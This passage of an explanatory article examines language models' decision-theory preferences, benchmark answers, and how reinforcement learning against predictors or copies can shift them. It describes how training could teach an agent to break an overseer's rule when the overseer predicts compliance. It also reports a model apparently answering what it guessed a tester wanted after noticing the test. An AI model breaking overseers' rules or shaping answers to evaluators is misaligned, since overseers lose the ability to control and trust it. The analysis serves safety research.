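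One transcript raises a further doubt, that Mythos 5 may have reported what it thought the question's author wanted. The question was a version of the termite blackmail letter with a scandal instead of termites, and Mythos 5 recommended refusing to pay. In its reasoning, it identified the Yudkowsky and Soares paper that contains the case, recalled their verdict, and concluded that this was the expected answer. Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being tested may have played some part.

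Some attitude questions also measure more than a preference between theories. Members of the DTBench team give an example in replies included in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Anthropic system card. A programmer's AI assistant notices that her new program will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT than EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but someone who accepts EDT could easily give it too, so including such questions makes the model's agreement with EDT look lower than it is. However, Opus 4.7 denies endorsing EDT when asked outright, even though it chooses the EDT answer to most of the questions.

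### Answers that change with the question

The decision theory an agent endorses may not reliably tell an overseer what the agent will choose. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 samples when asked for the correct decision theory. But in a separate test of philosophical views, Claude Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, although FDT recommends taking only one. It switched to one box when the prompt told it to set aside what philosophers think and give its own position, so its first answer may have been partly a report of expert opinion.

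Changing the payoffs is another way to find out why a model gives an answer. In an informal test in early 2026, seven models from different developers all chose one box. The tester then reduced the million dollars to $1,001 and kept the $1,000 in the transparent box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is now worth about $991 and taking both is worth about $1,010, so all three theories recommend taking both. Only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 changed their answers. Grok 4 calculated nearly the same two figures as DeepSeek and still chose one box.

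The prompt didn't specify the predictor's accuracy, so the other models' answers could be consistent with EDT or FDT if the models assumed it was above 99.95%. Grok's answer is harder to defend, because it chose the option that was worse by its own calculation. A model can learn from its training text that one-boxing is the sophisticated answer without learning why, and a test with the original payoffs wouldn't reveal this.

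Answers about decision theory therefore have the same limitation as the self-reports Blandfort and Pawar tested, which barely matched the models' behaviour. DTBench's attitude questions come closer to behaviour when they ask for a choice in a described situation, but the model still faces no consequences. Results for one model may also not apply to another from the same company. GPT-5.6 Sol always named FDT as the correct theory, while the smaller and older GPT 5.4 mini always defected, even against a player described as 100% similar.

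### What the reward depends on

Developers can use reinforcement learning to shape how a model chooses, because it makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The method used to calculate the reward can favour one decision theory over another.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, analysed an agent whose only goal is a high score from a grader, meaning an overseer who judges each choice after the agent makes it rather than one who predicts it. The grader wants the score to reflect the expected value of the outcome, and can estimate this in two ways. An evidential grader uses E(U | a, o), where a is the agent's act and o is what the grader has observed of the world. A causal grader uses E(U | do(a), o).

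The agent also has a decision theory, which it uses to choose the act with the best expected score. Oesterheld asked which theory describes the agent's behaviour if the agent's theory differs from the grader's, and found that the answer depends on what the grader looks at.

Suppose the grader in the database job counts the corrected records after the agent has finished. The score is then 100, 110, 0 or 10 regardless of which decision theory the grader accepts, because the grader has nothing to estimate. The agent's own theory therefore determines whether it follows the rule. An EDT agent complies and a CDT agent doesn't, as would happen if they cared about the records directly.

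Suppose the grader never sees the records and knows only whether the agent complied. With a 99% accurate overseer, an evidential grader gives 99 for complying and 11 for breaking the rule. A causal grader who thinks the agent had an even chance of having the permissions gives 50 for complying and 60 for breaking the rule. The agent's act causes its score in both cases, so EDT and CDT agents both comply under the evidential grader and break the rule under the causal one.

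Once the agent has acted, even a grader who is a causal theorist accepts that the best estimate of what it achieved is 99 if it complied and 11 if it broke the rule. But an agent rewarded with those scores will comply, which the grader considers irrational. To train the agent to break the rule, the grader would have to give scores that misstate how well the agent probably did.

Oesterheld concludes that designers who want to leave questions of decision theory to the grader must have the grader set the reward before observing the results. The rewards would then be less accurate, which could slow learning. If the grader uses both the act and the results, designers need to make sure the agent and the grader follow the same decision theory. The proof covers single decisions by an agent that already has beliefs about the world and follows either CDT or EDT. It doesn't establish which theory an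 agent would acquire through training.

### Learning by trial and error

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates the average reward of each action from experience, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of any random draw.

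If the agent in the database job currently complies with probability p, the overseer grants the permissions with the same probability, whatever the agent does on a particular occasion. On average, complying earns 100p and breaking the rule earns 100p + 10. For any fixed p, breaking the rule earns 10 more, so the agent learns from experience to break it more often. As p falls, both actions earn less, but the difference between them stays at 10. The agent ends up earning 10 per job, although an agent that always complied would earn 100.

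More generally, Bell and colleagues proved that such an agent can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy if it keeps exploring, forms accurate estimates and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. A policy is ratifiable if all the actions it takes have the highest expected reward when the environment responds to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. An agent that explores too little might settle on always taking one box, because it never learns what taking both would bring.

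Some agents never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a person must choose between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he expects to find them. Choosing each city half the time is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one. An agent that almost always takes its current favourite can't learn this policy, because Death follows it to whichever city it favours. Agents that randomize more smoothly did better in simulations of a similar problem. They reliably found the best policy if their randomness was reduced slowly enough.

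The result for Newcomb's problem depends on the predictor forecasting the agent's policy rather than each individual act. If an overseer could foresee each act with 99% accuracy, compliant runs would average 99 and rule-breaking runs 11, and the same learning method would favour complying. Bell and colleagues think that predicting the policy is more realistic for AI, because a program can draw random numbers that others can't foresee even if they have its source code. Their proof also doesn't cover methods that adjust a policy directly without estimating each action's value, and developers often use such methods for language models.

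### Evaluating whole policies

An agent could avoid this trap by comparing whole policies instead of single acts. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that does this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of reasoning for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. When an infra-Bayesian agent has no good basis for assigning probabilities, it considers a set of possible models, judges each policy by its expected value under the model least favourable to that policy, and picks the policy that scores highest.

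The researchers gave the agent a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. A predictor with accuracy R reads the probability p that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box with probability p(2R − 1) + 1 − R. The agent's average payoff in dollars is therefore

10[p(2R − 1) + 1 − R] + (1 − p).

This increases with p if R is above 0.55, which is the EDT threshold for these sums. In simulations, the agent took one box when the accuracy was above that threshold and both boxes when it was below.

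The test doesn't show that an agent can learn to take one box. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way predictions depend on its policy, so it only had to find the best value of p. It also had just one model to consider, so the worst-case rule made no difference. Aryal and colleagues write that their agent takes one box for the right reason, unlike EDT, but an EDT agent would switch at the same accuracy.

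The worst-case rule would matter if the agent didn't know how accurate the overseer was. Suppose the agent in the database job knows only that R is between 50% and 90%. If it always complies, its worst case is an overseer who guesses, which gives it 50. If it always breaks the rule, its worst case is a 90% accurate overseer, which gives it 20. If it complies half the time, it gets 55 whatever the overseer's accuracy, and no other policy guarantees as much. But if the overseer is 90% accurate, always complying would give it 90, which is 35 more than the cautious policy. Aryal and colleagues found a similar trade-off in an experiment without a predictor. Their agent avoided most of the disasters suffered by agents with badly wrong beliefs, but it did much worse than ordinary agents that knew the world was mostly safe.

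### Training Kimi against copies of itself

In an experiment from August 2026, researchers tested whether training could change a language model's decision theory. They trained Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In one version, two market stallholders must each hold or slash their prices. The researchers told Kimi in the prompt that the other stallholder was an instance of the same model reading the same text. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. A lone defector got 2 points, or 10 in some versions, and the other player lost 1.

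Kimi produced 16 responses to each prompt. The researchers scored each response by its average payoff against the other 15, then reinforced those that beat the group's average and discouraged those below it. If about 90% of Kimi's responses cooperate, a cooperating response in a large group would average 0.8 points and a defecting one 1.8. So training makes defection more common, even though every response would earn 1 point if they all cooperated and nothing if they all defected.

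The method behaves like a CDT agent because it compares responses drawn from the same policy. All 16 responses face nearly the same mixture of opponents, so defecting always earns more. A response that cooperates on the grounds that "my copy will probably do as I do" scores below average, and training makes such reasoning rarer. The method never compares a policy of cooperating with a policy of defecting, a comparison that would favour cooperation. Bell and colleagues described the same problem, although Kimi's training adjusted the policy directly.

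After 70 training steps, Kimi's answers about decision theory had changed along with its play. It was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked for the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from matching only EDT to matching only CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The net change was about 32% of the answers that had matched only EDT. Only three of the 24 questions were about a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, while seven involved a predictor. Training on one kind of Newcomb-like problem had therefore affected Kimi's recommendations in others, including the kind an overseer might create.

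The size of the change depended on the question's wording. When asked whether cooperating against a twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational, Kimi never answered "yes" in 20 attempts before training, but did so 18 times afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum where most users favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it never answered "yes" before or after training. Mentioning the forum led it to reason its way back to cooperation.

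Defecting in this game isn't by itself a sign of CDT. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so EDT recommends cooperating only if the informativeness is above 0.5. A model that considered every cooperation rate equally likely would have an informativeness of only one third. Kimi's changed answers on other problems and on abstract questions are stronger evidence.

The researchers chose the set-up to produce the effect with as few resources as possible, and they tested only one model. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games like these. Ordinary training with several agents might create a similar pressure, which could be weaker and less consistent but last much longer. Developers might be able to cancel it with other training. So far, the broader trend has been the opposite, with more capable models tending to favor CDT less.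 Either this pressure has been weak in their training or something else has outweighed it.

Using the same method on the database job could train an agent to break rules. Suppose the overseer applies a probe before the agent starts to reason. All 16 runs of a job begin with the same activations, so they all get the same prediction and the same permissions. Within each group, runs that break the rule always earn 10 more than runs that comply, so training reinforces rule-breaking. As the agent changes, the probe would start to predict rule-breaking, and the agent would end up with 10 per job instead of 100. If the overseer instead predicted each run with a copy of the agent that used the same random draws, compliant runs would get the permissions and rule-breaking runs would not, so the same training would teach the agent to comply.
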